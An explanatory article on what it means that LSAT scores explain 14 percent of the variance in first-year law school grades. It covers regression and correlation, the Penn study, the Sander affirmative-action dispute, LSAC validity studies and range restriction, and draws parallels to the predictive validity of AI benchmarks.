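# What a 14 percent explained variance means: the LSAT, law school grades and AI benchmarks

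## What predictive validity and explained variance mean

The Law School Admission Test (LSAT) is a standardized exam that American law schools use to choose students. In the 1990s, a study at one law school found that LSAT scores explained 14 percent of the variance in first-year grades. Such a low figure raises the question of how much anyone should rely on the test. People who build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence face a similar question, because they judge systems by scores on standard sets of tasks, called benchmarks, but care mostly about what happens afterward. To decide whether the answer for law students also applies to AI systems, we first need to know what "explained 14 percent of the variance" means, which is narrower than it sounds.

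### The law school test and the AI benchmark

The not-for-profit Law School Admission Council (LSAC) writes and runs the LSAT. The multiple-choice part has four 35-minute sections. Three count towards the score, and LSAC uses the other to try out new questions. According to LawHub's *What's in the LSAT?*, two of the scored sections test logical reasoning. For each question, the candidate reads a short argument and, for example, identifies a flaw or an unstated assumption. The third scored section tests the reading of long, dense passages. Until August 2024 the test also had a section on analytical reasoning. Every student in LSAC's *Summary of 2021-2025 LSAT Correlation Study Results* sat that older version, so even the newest evidence on prediction is about a slightly different test from today's.

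LSAT scores run from 120 to 180, a scale law schools have used since 1991. The test appeals to schools partly because it gives them one measure for comparing all applicants directly, according to LSAC's *About the LSAT* (2024), whereas undergraduate grades mean different things at different colleges and in different subjects. Prediction is an older reason for using it. In 1945 Frank Bowles, director of admissions at Columbia University, wrote to the College Entrance Examination Board to suggest such a test, and LSAC's *LSAT Validity* reproduces the seven requirements in his letter, starting with "high predictive value". Law schools have also used the LSAT to meet the American Bar Association's accreditation Standard 503, which called for a "valid and reliable admission test", though 2Civility's *ABA Votes to Allow Law Schools To Bypass Standardized Test Requirement* reports a 2024 vote that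 lets schools apply to admit whole classes without one.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In the paper's example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a collection of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one.

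Benchmark scores help researchers decide which changes to a model count as improvements and what to study next. They have also influenced funding. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the modern practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American military research agency, needed a way to tell whether the projects it funded were making progress. Scores also guide the choice of a model for deployment, meaning use by real people on real tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) treats informing that choice as the whole purpose of a leaderboard, the public ranking of models by score. Nobody can test a system on every input it will meet, so a benchmark has to serve as a proxy. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark's value lies in reliably predicting how the system will perform in practice.

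### Correlation, the regression line and explained variance

Most LSAT studies try to predict the first-year average, a student's mean grade in the first year of law school. Testing specialists use the term "criterion" for the later outcome that a test is meant to predict. Here are five invented students, with the criterion in the third column.

| Student | LSAT score | First-year average | Prediction from the line | Residual |
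|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 3.1 | 2.8 | +0.3 |
| B | 155 | 2.4 | 2.9 | −0.5 |
| C | 160 | 2.9 | 3.0 | −0.1 |
| D | 165 | 3.6 | 3.1 | +0.5 |
| E | 170 | 3.0 | 3.2 | −0.2 |

The mean grade is 3.0. Someone who knew nothing about the students individually would do best to guess 3.0 for all of them. Someone who knew their LSAT scores could use the regression line, which is the straight line that makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. For this class the line is

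predicted grade = 3.0 + 0.02 × (LSAT score − 160),

so ten more points on the test raise the prediction by 0.2 of a grade point. A residual is the actual grade minus the predicted one. Student D did half a grade point better than the line predicts, and student B half a grade point worse.

Explained variance compares the misses under the two ways of guessing. With 3.0 for everybody the misses are 0.1, −0.6, −0.1, 0.6 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.74. With the line, the squared residuals add up to 0.64. The line has removed 0.10 out of 0.74, which is 0.135, or about 14 percent. In general,

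R² = 1 − (sum of squared residuals) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the mean).

Variance is the average of those squared distances from the mean, hence the name.

The correlation, r, comes from the same table. We multiply each student's difference from the mean LSAT score by the same student's difference from the mean grade, and the products add up to 5. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, √(250 × 0.74), or 13.6, gives 0.37. A correlation of 1 means that all the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 means that they lie on a falling one, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relation, though there may be a curved one. With a single predictor, R² is r squared. Law schools usually add undergraduate grades to the equation, and R² is then the square of the correlation between predicted and actual law school grades. That correlation is one of the figures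 that LSAC reports to each school under the procedures in *First-Year Performance LSAT and UGPA Correlation Studies* (2024).

Five students are enough to illustrate the calculation, but too few to show whether LSAT scores predict grades. Even if the two were unrelated, a line fitted to five students would explain 25 percent of the variance on average, because it would fit chance variation in the data. Chance can inflate a correlation across a handful of AI models in the same way.

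### How much 14 percent improves a prediction

The LSAT's actual R² is 0.14, so the correlation r is √0.14, or 0.37. The spread of grades around their mean is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The standard deviation is also the typical error of guessing the mean for every student. The typical error around the regression line is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − R²), which here is √0.86, or 0.93. Predicting grades from the LSAT therefore reduces the typical error by only 7 percent. If grades at a school have a standard deviation of 0.40, the typical error falls from 0.40 to 0.37.

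The figures 0.37, 14 percent and 7 percent all correctly describe the same relation, but a writer can make the test look respectable or worthless by choosing among them. The correlation gives the slope in standard units: a student one standard deviation above the mean on the LSAT has a predicted grade 0.37 standard deviations above the mean. The 7 percent reduction in error is the relevant figure for forecasting one person's grade, and the test is close to useless for that purpose. Even a correlation of 0.6 leaves 80 percent of the original error, and halving the error takes a correlation of 0.87. A weak predictor can still be useful for choosing a class from a large pool of applicants.

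In statistics, "explained" means "accounted for by the line", so the 14 percent is the share of the variation in grades that the line relating them to LSAT scores accounts for. It doesn't show what causes grades to vary, and it doesn't mean that the test gets 14 percent of students right or that reasoning ability makes up 14 percent of a grade. The other 86 percent includes effort, health, teaching, differences between examiners, and legal ability the test fails to measure, along with any luck. The figure also depends on the group studied. If all the students in a class have similar LSAT scores, the small differences between those scores can explain little of the variation in their grades.

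Explaining 14 percent of the variance with a single exam looks less weak beside the results of the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which Freiesleben and Zezulka examine at length. Researchers had data on more than 4,200 families, whom interviewers had questioned six times over 15 years, and tried to predict how the children were faring at 15. They submitted 160 models, many of which used machine learning. The organisers scored the models on a scale that works like R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The best score for school grades was 0.19, compared with 0.14 for the exam. The best scores for material hardship and a lay-off were 0.23 and 0.03. The comparison is loose, because no admissions office had selected the teenagers and because the organisers scored the models on a separate set of cases, which is a harder test than fitting a line to grades already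 in hand.

For an AI benchmark, the same calculation needs a table with one row per model, a column for the benchmark score and a column for some measure of success in deployment. R² is then the share of the variation in deployment success across models that the benchmark score accounts for. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes a similar measure as the standard for judging leaderboards, the correlation between models' ranks on the tasks tested and their ranks on tasks outside the test.

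A correlation does not measure the general level of performance, which matters more for AI than for law students. If every model did twelve points worse in use than on the benchmark, the correlation between the two sets of scores would still be 1. Something close to this happened with ImageNet, an influential test of image recognition. Researchers rebuilt it with new pictures, following the original procedure. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new version, but their ranking stayed the same. A buyer could have used the old scores to choose the best of several models, but not to estimate how often it would be wrong.

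### What a score measures, what it predicts, and whether that matters

Interpreting these statistics involves three separate questions: whether the test measures the ability it is supposed to, whether it predicts a later outcome, and whether that outcome is the one people care about.

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. LSAC supports its case for the LSAT's construct validity partly by surveying law teachers about the skills their students need, most recently in a 2018 study described in LSAC's *The Law School Admission Test*. Such evidence is less consistent for benchmarks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models, and only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. They also note that about a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a particular structured format. A model may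 therefore lose marks for bad formatting even when its answer is right, so the score reflects formatting ability as well as the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

The LSAT's reliability coefficient is consistently above 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means that a candidate who sat the test again would probably get a similar score. Reliability is separate from predictive validity, because even a perfectly repeatable test could have no bearing on grades.

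Predictive validity is how well a score predicts the criterion, and researchers can measure it only by waiting for the outcome and comparing it with the score. In the autumn of 1947, first-year students at nine law schools sat a three-hour trial version of the LSAT, and researchers compared their scores with their grades at the end of the year. LSAC still runs studies like this free of charge, and 163 law schools took part in one recent round. LSAC has an interest in the results, but the method is sound and the schools supply the grades.

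Even a flawless test of legal reasoning might predict grades poorly, because grades also depend on stamina and on who teaches the course. A test might also predict grades without measuring anything a law school wants to select for, as a test of typing speed might where students type their exams.

AI benchmarks mostly lack this follow-up. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) concludes that researchers rarely check benchmarks against the deployment outcomes they are supposed to represent, and *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) calls the link between academic scores and practical usefulness "relatively unmapped". Both works set out to criticise current practice, but the review by Bean and colleagues supports them, finding that only 31.2 percent of articles compared their benchmark to a more realistic setting. The LSAT's 14 percent is modest, but it looks better by comparison because most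 benchmarks have no equivalent figure.

The choice of criterion also matters. First-year grades are convenient because schools record them for nearly everyone within a year of admission. But they don't measure legal work directly, and they leave out students who drop out mid-year, who have no first-year average to predict. Buros, a centre that reviews published tests, advises readers of a validity study to ask which criterion the researchers used, why they chose it, and whether it is itself a good measure.

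For AI systems, it is less settled which outcome a benchmark should predict. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks, so a strong correlation between two benchmarks may show only that two artificial exercises are similar. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* proposes evaluating instead whether working with a system improves people's learning, decisions and collaboration over time. An AI tutor, for example, could raise pupils' homework marks while they use it but leave them no better at the subject afterwards. A benchmark that predicted those marks perfectly would have excellent predictive validity for homework marks, but it would not show whether pupils had learned the subject.

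Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat validity as a property of how a score is used, and they split the reasoning from score to decision into steps, each with its own conditions. In the last step, the forecast must be accurate, but the rule for acting on scores must also reflect the decision-maker's values, treat different groups fairly and avoid damaging the wider system. R² cannot show whether a rule meets these further conditions.

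## Where the 14 percent figure comes from and what national studies find

The 14 percent figure became known through an argument about who should get into law school, but it came from research on how women experienced the University of Pennsylvania Law School. In January 1990 Ann Bartow, a third-year student there, approached the law professor Lani Guinier about making a film on the subject. Guinier suggested first finding out whether other students shared Bartow's complaints, so Bartow sent a questionnaire to all 712 students. The 366 replies showed such marked differences between men and women that Guinier and her co-authors asked the school for its grade records.

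### The University of Pennsylvania study

The school supplied anonymous records for 981 students in the classes of 1990 to 1993, with their LSAT scores, college grades and law school averages. *Becoming Gentlemen* (Guinier, Fine and colleagues, 1994) found that men and women entered with almost identical credentials. On the LSAT, then scored on a scale ending at 48, men averaged 40.98 and women 40.87. But by the end of the first year, men averaged 0.93 on the school's grading scale and women 0.77, and men were almost three times as likely as women to be in the top tenth of the class.

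The researchers needed LSAT scores and college grades mainly to check whether they could account for this gap. They fitted the following equation to 901 first-year records:

predicted first-year average = −2.654 + 0.048 × LSAT score + 0.410 × college grade average + 0.161 if the student is a man.

The last term is the difference in first-year grades between a man and a woman with the same LSAT score and college grades. It is as large as the difference between men's and women's raw averages, so LSAT scores and college grades accounted for none of the gap. The whole equation explained 23 percent of the variance in first-year grades, and similar equations for cumulative averages at the end of the second and third years explained 24 and 23 percent.

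As the only predictor, the LSAT explained 14 percent of the variance in first-year grades and 15 percent in second-year grades. Guinier, Fine and Jane Balin gave the 14 percent figure in a 1997 book based on the study, and Guinier (1998) quotes the passage in her notes to *Reframing the Affirmative Action Debate*.

The 1994 numbers provide a rough check on the later 14 percent figure. LSAT scores at Penn had a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, so a student one standard deviation above the mean had a predicted average about 0.20 higher than a student at the mean. Grades had a standard deviation of about 0.51, so this difference is 0.39 of a standard deviation. If the three predictors hardly overlap, the LSAT's own share of the variance is the square of 0.39, or 15 percent, which is close to the later figure. The LSAT was easily the most informative predictor, since the same calculation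 gives about 6 percent for college grades and 2 percent for gender. The three shares add up to the 23 percent in the article.

The 14 percent figure is approximate even for Penn. With about 900 students, chance alone could move the result from roughly 10 to 18 percent. Penn also required first-year teachers to give about 20 percent of each class the grade Excellent, 40 percent Good and 40 percent Qualified, so a first-year average measured how a student had done relative to classmates. All of these students had got into the same selective school, and few had low LSAT scores, which tends to reduce the correlation between scores and grades. Guinier and colleagues warned that their findings might not apply to schools with other traditions and teaching methods.

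### "Fourteen percent better than random"

Guinier used the figure in a lecture at the University of Kentucky in February 1997. Her argument was mainly about fairness. She said that within every racial and ethnic group, scores on admission tests rise with family income, partly because richer families can pay for coaching. A school that admits students by test score therefore admits them partly by wealth. Defenders of the tests answer that the scores predict first-year grades, and Guinier replied that they barely do. People, including some at LSAC, had told her that nationwide the LSAT was "about nine percent better than random" at predicting the variation in first-year grades. At Penn the figure was 14 percent, which left 86 percent of the variance unexplained.

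The 86 percent is correct, but a listener would probably take "better than random" to mean that predictions from the LSAT come true 14 percent more often than guesses, which R² does not measure. A success rate depends on what counts as a success. Suppose we pick two students at random and bet that the one with the higher LSAT score will get the higher grades. If scores and grades both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.37, we would win about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if we chose by coin toss. That is 12 percentage points, or about a quarter, better than the coin toss. A different bet would give a different number from the same R².

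The test still looks weak on this measure, since it picks the wrong student in 38 of every 100 pairs. But Guinier's audience could not have worked out from "fourteen percent" that it picks the right student in the other 62.

The lecture also mixed two scales. Shortly before the remark about the LSAT, Guinier put the average correlation between the SAT, the college admission test, and first-year college grades at "about thirty percent". The correlations cited in her notes are 0.32 to 0.36, which correspond to between 10 and 13 percent of the variance. The nine percent for the LSAT was a share of the variance and corresponds to a correlation of 0.30, so the two tests predict about equally well. Anyone who compared 30 percent with nine percent would have thought the SAT more than three times as good.

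The nine percent figure is doubtful because it came from conversations, and LSAC's own summary for 1990 to 1992 gives a median correlation of 0.41, or about 17 percent of the variance. If the summary is right, the LSAT predicted grades slightly less well at Penn than at a typical law school, the opposite of what Guinier claimed.

She also told her audience that on a graph the scores were "all over the map", and that some students with perfect LSAT scores had earned some of the lowest grades. A correlation of 0.37 would lead us to expect both. A perfect score of 48 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the Penn average, so the regression line predicts a grade about 0.64 standard deviations above the class mean. The typical error in that prediction is larger, at 0.93 standard deviations. About one perfect scorer in four would therefore finish below the class average, and about one in fifty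 would finish in the bottom tenth.

### A second 14 percent and the dispute over group differences

Another 14 percent figure, easily confused with Penn's, appeared in 2006 in a dispute over affirmative action. Richard Sander, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had argued in 2004 that racial preferences in admission harm many of the Black students they are meant to help. In his view, preferences place students among classmates with much stronger credentials, where they get low grades and learn less than they would have elsewhere. Part of his evidence came from a survey that he and two colleagues had carried out in 1995 at about twenty law schools.

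In *Affirmative Action in American Law Schools* (2006), four critics, including Lempert and Kidder, reanalysed the survey data on the first-semester grades of 4,257 students. Race and gender alone explained 5.9 percent of the variance in those grades. Adding LSAT scores and undergraduate grades raised the total to 19.9 percent, a gain of 14 percentage points.

Penn's figure is for the LSAT alone, over a full year at one school. The 2006 figure is for the LSAT and college grades together, over one semester at many schools, and it counts only what they add once race and gender are already in the equation. That last condition matters considerably because Black students in the survey had much weaker credentials on average than their classmates. Part of the variation in grades is therefore associated with both race and credentials, and it is counted toward whichever enters the equation first.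 In Sander's version of the equation, the coefficients for race and gender are all close to zero, yet the equation still explains 19 percent of the variance, so LSAT scores and college grades must account for nearly all of that when they enter first. "Only 14 percent" fairly describes what they add to race and gender, but it understates how well they predict law school grades by themselves.

The main disagreement was over the gap between Black and white students' law school grades. In *A Reply to Critics*, Sander (2005) claimed that differences in entering credentials account for 90 to 94 percent of it. Sander put the gap at about two standard deviations. A large LSAC study had found that Black students' grades were about one-eighth of a standard deviation lower than their credentials predicted. That shortfall is about 6 percent of the gap, which leaves 94 percent for credentials. Sander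 allowed for a shortfall of up to 10 percent, which gives the lower figure of 90 percent.

Lempert and colleagues argued that if credentials explain only about a sixth of the variance in grades, credentials cannot cause anything like nine-tenths of the gap. An example with eight invented students shows that the two percentages need not conflict.

| Group | LSAT score | Grades of the two students | Average grade |
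|---|---|---|---|
| A | 165 | 3.55 and 2.85 | 3.2 |
| A | 155 | 3.35 and 2.65 | 3.0 |
| B | 155 | 3.35 and 2.65 | 3.0 |
| B | 145 | 3.15 and 2.45 | 2.8 |

The regression line for all eight students rises by 0.02 of a grade point for each point on the LSAT. Every student's grade average is 0.35 above or below the line, a large miss compared with the differences the line predicts. The squared distances from the overall mean of 3.0 add up to 1.14, and the squared residuals to 0.98, so the LSAT explains 14 percent of the variance. Group A averages 3.1 and group B 2.9. Group A's average LSAT score is ten points higher, which at 0.02 per point predicts a gap of exactly 0.2, so the LSAT accounts for the entire gap between the groups even though it explains only 14 percent of the variance among individuals.

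This is possible because every individual prediction error lowers R², but the difference between two group averages includes only what is left after the errors cancel out within each group. To see whether the groups differ beyond their scores, we have to compare students with the same score. Here the students who scored 155 average 3.0 in both groups. If those in group B had averaged 2.8, the LSAT would not account for the whole gap, whatever R² was.

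Sander was right mathematically that a factor can explain a small share of the variance among individuals and still explain a large share of the difference between groups. However, Lempert and colleagues found an error in his comparison, which counted students as white if they did not state their race. Once those students had their own category, being Black was associated with slightly lower grades at a given level of credentials. The effect was statistically significant but small, and the critics themselves advised against making much of it.

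The critics had a much better case on causes. "Account for" in the table means only that the line passes through both group averages. The table would look the same if poor schooling, or fear of confirming a stereotype, had lowered both group B's test scores and its law school grades. Lempert and colleagues argued that if every student in the survey were simply assigned identical LSAT scores and college grades, most of the differences in law school grades would remain, including large differences between Black and white students, because the new scores would not have changed what the students had learned before law school. They also cited an example from the biologist Richard Lewontin, in which genes account for all the differences in height among plants within each of two groups, and the environment accounts for all the difference between the groups. The example shows that individual and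 group differences can have separate causes, as the critics said, but it also supports the other side, because it means we can infer little about a factor's share of the group differences from its share of the individual ones.

Sander went further and attributed nearly all of the gap in credentials to racial preferences. This claim concerns how classes would look if schools admitted students without those preferences, and a regression on students admitted under the existing system cannot settle it. As Lempert and colleagues pointed out, a different policy would send students to different schools, and the relation between scores and grades might change. The effect of low grades on a student's chances of becoming a lawyer is a further question, which depends on bar examination results.

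Neither Sander nor his critics thought the LSAT predicted an individual student's performance well. The critics note that Sander acknowledged that credentials leave much of the variation in performance unexplained. They also quote a 1995 article in which he wrote that such measures "aren't very strong predictors", even if nothing better was available before law school began.

### LSAC's studies, school by school

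LSAC's annual studies cover most American law schools, whereas Penn was one school and Sander's survey covered about twenty. LSAC calculates the correlations for each school separately, normally combining three entering classes of full-time students to smooth out yearly differences. The national figure is the mean of the schools' correlations.

Pooling all the students would be misleading, because a grade means different things at different schools. In the 2025 study, the schools' average LSAT scores ranged from about 145 to about 170. A student with a 155 would have one of the highest scores at a school near the bottom of that range and one of the lowest at a school near the top, and would probably get grades to match. Students with the same score would therefore have very different grades in a national pool, which would hide much of the relation between scores and grades within each school.

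LSAC has reasons for using first-year grades besides getting them quickly. *Predictive Validity of the LSAT* (Stilwell, Dalessandro and Reese, 2011) states that averaging grades over a year's courses evens out differences between hard and easy subjects and between strict and lenient teachers. First-year students at a school also take mostly the same courses, whereas later averages depend on the courses each student chose.

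The table gives the mean raw correlations from LSAC's February 2026 report, for students who enrolled. The last column combines college grades with the average LSAT score. LSAC also publishes higher estimates for the whole pool of applicants.

| Study year | Average LSAT score | Highest LSAT score | College grades | LSAT and college grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
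| 2017 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 2018 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 2019 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 2020 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 2021 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 2023 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 2024 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 2025 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Squaring the correlations shows that the average score explains between 14 and 18 percent of the variance, and the highest score between 12 and 14 percent. Penn's 14 percent, a correlation of 0.37, is therefore ordinary, perhaps slightly low. The figures look steadier from year to year than they are, because each study shares two of its three entering classes with the one before.

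Many candidates sit the LSAT more than once, so the table has two LSAT columns. The average score is the better predictor at most schools, probably because it evens out good and bad days. In 2025, when LSAC combined each version of the score with college grades, the average predicted better at 138 of 154 schools.

College grades predict first-year law school grades less well than the LSAT does, and the difference has grown. Entering students had a mean undergraduate average of 3.34 in the 2016 study and 3.56 in the 2025 study. LSAC argues that so many grades are now near the top of the scale that it is hard to use them to tell strong students apart. College grades still add information to the prediction because, among enrolled students, they are almost unrelated to LSAT scores. Together, LSAT scores and college grades had a correlation of 0.50 with first-year grades in 2025, which means they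 explained 25 percent of the variance.

Individual schools can differ widely from the national average. In 2025 the correlation between average LSAT score and first-year grades ranged from 0.15 at one school to 0.61 at another, so the LSAT explained about 2 percent of the variance in grades at the first and 37 percent at the second. Half of the 154 schools fell between 0.38 and 0.47. With about 457 students at a typical school, we would expect chance alone to give the correlations a standard deviation of about 0.04, even if the LSAT predicted grades equally well everywhere. The actual standard deviation was 0.08, so most of the variation between schools is real. Part of that variation arises because LSAT scores vary more within some schools than within others.

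A study of one law school could therefore have produced a figure well above or below 14 percent, and the researchers could not have known that their school was unusual. The same caution applies to an AI benchmark compared with results at a single company.

### Earlier decades

The LSAT's predictive power has changed only a little over time. The correlation had a median of 0.41 for 1990 to 1992, then fell to 0.32 in the 2007 study and 0.33 in 2008, which is 10 or 11 percent of the variance. Stilwell and colleagues reported a mean of 0.36 for both 2009 and 2010. Anthony, Dalessandro and Trierweiler (2016), in *Predictive Validity of the LSAT*, a later report in the same series, gave 0.37 for 2013 and 0.39 for 2014. By 2016 the figure was back at 0.41. Some of these figures are medians and some are means, and the participating schools changed, so small differences matter little. The test had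 not necessarily got worse when the figures were lower, since Stilwell and colleagues attributed part of the decline to enrolled students' scores becoming more alike.

Correlations for the LSAT and college grades combined go back further. LSAC's summary of studies from 1948 to 1975 reported a median correlation of 0.45 with law school grades. The average was 0.49 for 1990 to 1992, 0.47 in 2009 and 2010, and 0.50 in 2025. LSAC changed both the test and its scoring scale over that time, but the accuracy of the prediction changed little.

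These correlations all come from the data that produced the equations, and an equation always fits its own data somewhat too well. An admissions office uses last year's equation on next year's applicants, so LSAC has tested how well that works. Stilwell and colleagues took each school's equation from the classes that entered in 2006 to 2008 and used it to predict the grades of students who entered in 2009. The mean correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.46, almost the same as the 0.47 within the original data. It was above 0.4 at 80 percent of schools. In equivalent tests in the late 1970s, between 73 and 82 percent of schools were above that level, and in later tests the share ranged from just over 68 percent in 2005 and 2006 to 86 percent in 1990 to 1992. This is good evidence that the relation is stable. The samples are large and the equations simple, so an accidental fit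 is unlikely.

In their technical report, Stilwell and colleagues state that the LSAT accounted for about 55 percent of the variance and college grades for about 45 percent. The 55 percent can't be compared directly with Penn's 14 percent, because the two shares divide only the variance that the equation explains, which is why they add up to 100 percent. A combined correlation of 0.47 explains 22 percent of the total variance, and the LSAT's 55 percent share of that is 12 percent of the total. The 58 percent that Anthony and colleagues report for 2013 is also a share of the explained variance.

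### A check from outside LSAC

LSAC owns the test and chooses how to describe the results. It refers to "strong predictive validity" in its 2026 report, and in the 2011 report it calls a combined correlation of 0.47 "high", though that leaves 78 percent of the variance unexplained. LSAC also decides which schools to leave out, and it dropped three of 173 from the 2009 and 2010 summary, saying that their selection methods had distorted their results. Leaving out three schools could hardly have changed the average much, but outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because LSAC gives each school's results only to that school.

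Alexia Brunet Marks and Scott Moss, law professors at the University of Colorado, studied the records of about 1,400 students at two law schools. In *What Predicts Law Student Success?* (2016), they complained that earlier studies of the LSAT had failed to control for other facts about applicants. Wash Park Prophet's blog post about the study, *what predicts law school grades* (2016), gives the main figures. The correlation with first-year grades was 0.36 for the LSAT and 0.27 for college grades. The LSAT alone therefore explained 13 percent of the variance in first-year grades, close to Penn's result and to LSAC's figures for the highest score.

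The study's other results are less favourable to the LSAT. The test and college grades together explained only 15 percent of the variance in first-year grades, compared with 22 percent in a large national study that the blog post mentions. College grades added little to the prediction, probably because they overlapped with LSAT scores more at these two schools than at most. College grades were also slightly better than the LSAT at predicting grades over all of law school. LSAC judges the LSAT by first-year grades, which may therefore show the test at its best, although at Penn it predicted second-year grades no worse than first-year grades.

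ABA Journal's *Is the LSAT overrated by law school officials?* reports that, according to the researchers, a six-point difference in LSAT scores can affect where an applicant gets in and whether a school offers a scholarship, but predicts a difference of only 0.1 in law school grades. How small that is depends on how closely grades bunch together, and a correlation of 0.36 describes much the same relation but sounds more impressive. Marks and Moss concluded that schools give the LSAT more weight than its predictive power justifies. Adding other information about applicants improved the predictions, but according to Wash Park Prophet, even their fullest equation explained only 28 percent of the variance in first-year grades.

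## Why the correlation is lower among admitted students

Researchers can compare LSAT scores with law school grades only for people who enrolled, because rejected applicants have no grades to compare. Schools rejected many of them partly because of their LSAT scores, so the people missing from the data are mostly low scorers. Without them, the test looks like a weaker predictor than it would if everyone who applied had attended. Statisticians call this restriction of range. It affects the Penn figure, LSAC's raw correlations and the results of Marks and Moss.

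### How selection lowers a correlation

AccessLex's *Understanding the Impact of Range Restriction on LSAT Correlation Studies* illustrates the effect with 5,000 simulated students. Their LSAT scores range from 120 to 180 with an average of 150, and the correlation between scores and first-year grades is 0.45. If a school admits only those who scored 155 or higher, the correlation among its students is 0.19. If it also fails to attract anyone above 165, the correlation is 0.14. The explained variance falls from 20 percent to 4 percent and then to 2 percent, although no student's score or grade has changed.

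When a school selects students on test scores, the line relating scores to grades can stay the same. Ten more points on the test still raise the predicted grade by the same amount, and actual grades still differ from the predictions by as much as before. But the admitted students' scores are closer together, so their predicted grades are too, and the line accounts for a smaller share of the variation in grades. If a school admitted only people who scored exactly 165, the LSAT would explain none of the differences in their grades, even if it had been a good way to choose them. Comparisons that include only the strongest AI models have the same problem.

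### Correcting the Penn figure

We can reverse this reasoning to estimate the correlation among all applicants. Suppose the variance of first-year grades at Penn is 100 units, of which the LSAT explains 14 and leaves 86 unexplained. Suppose also that the applicants' LSAT scores had twice the standard deviation of the students' scores. Variance grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the explained part would be four times as large, or 56 units, while the unexplained part would still be 86. The LSAT would then explain 56 units out of 142, or 39 percent, and the correlation would be 0.63 instead of 0.37.

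The general formula is

r_c = r·u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)),

where r is the raw correlation, r_c is the corrected one, and u is the applicants' standard deviation divided by the students'. Statisticians know it as Thorndike's Case II, and it applies to direct selection, in which a school admits people on the test score alone.

The result depends heavily on the ratio u, and the factor of two for Penn is only an assumption. Penn's students had a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, so a factor of two would put the applicants' standard deviation at about 8.2.

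| Applicants' spread ÷ students' spread (u) | Corrected correlation | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.37 | 14% |
| 1.2 | 0.44 | 19% |
| 1.4 | 0.49 | 24% |
| 1.6 | 0.54 | 29% |
| 2.0 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 2.5 | 0.71 | 50% |

The correction raises the explained share of variance, but the test predicts individual grades no more accurately. The typical miss from the regression line was 0.47 of a grade point among Penn's students, and it would be the same among applicants. If Penn had admitted applicants at random, we would expect grades to vary more, with a standard deviation of about 0.61 instead of 0.51, so the same misses would make up a smaller part of the total variation.

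### Selection on two credentials

LSAC can measure how varied each school's applicants are because it holds the LSAT scores and college grades of everyone who applied. In the 2025 study, its correction raised the mean correlation between average LSAT score and first-year grades from 0.42 to 0.60, which increased the explained variance from 18 to 36 percent. The correlation for college grades rose from 0.24 to 0.42. The correlation for the two credentials together rose from 0.50 to 0.66, or 44 percent of the variance.

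LSAC needs a more complex formula than Thorndike's because law schools select on both credentials, and many let a strong one make up for a weak one. This is called compensatory admission, and it changes the relation between the two credentials. Here is an example of an invented school with 100 applicants.

| | Low college grades | Middling college grades | High college grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High LSAT** | 8, admitted | 9, admitted | 16, admitted |
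| **Middling LSAT** | 9, rejected | 16, admitted | 9, admitted |
| **Low LSAT** | 16, rejected | 9, rejected | 8, admitted |

If we count low, middling and high as 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between LSAT scores and college grades is 0.24 among all 100 applicants, so people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. Among the 66 the school admits, the correlation is −0.30. The school admits applicants with low LSAT scores only if they have high college grades, but it admits some who have high LSAT scores and low grades.

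The correlation also falls at real law schools, but by less, probably because they consider other things besides LSAT scores and college grades. In 2025 the mean correlation between the two was 0.25 among applicants and −0.05 among enrolled students, and at individual schools the figure for enrolled students ranged from −0.50 to 0.39. Lin and Humphreys, in *Predictions of Academic Performance in Graduate and Professional School*, also found correlations close to zero or slightly negative among 1,230 students who entered one law school between 1968 and 1972. The school had admitted them on a weighted sum of LSAT scores and college grades, with a fairly high cutoff.

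Compensatory admission makes each credential look less useful than it is. Students with low LSAT scores tend to have the good college records that got them in, and the abilities behind those records raise their law school grades. This hides part of the disadvantage that goes with a low score. In the 2010 data, Stilwell and colleagues found that the LSAT's mean correlation with first-year grades was 0.33 at the 110 schools where LSAT scores and college grades were negatively correlated, and 0.40 at the 58 schools where that correlation was between 0 and 0.2. The mean correlation between college grades and first-year grades was 0.25 at the first group of schools and 0.33 at the second.

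LSAC's correction, which uses the Pearson–Lawley formulas, accounts for both effects. It starts with the prediction equation and its typical error among enrolled students. It then calculates what the correlations would be if LSAT scores and college grades had the same spread, and the same correlation with each other, as they do among applicants. LSAC can observe the correlation between the two credentials among applicants, so only the correlations with law school grades are estimates.

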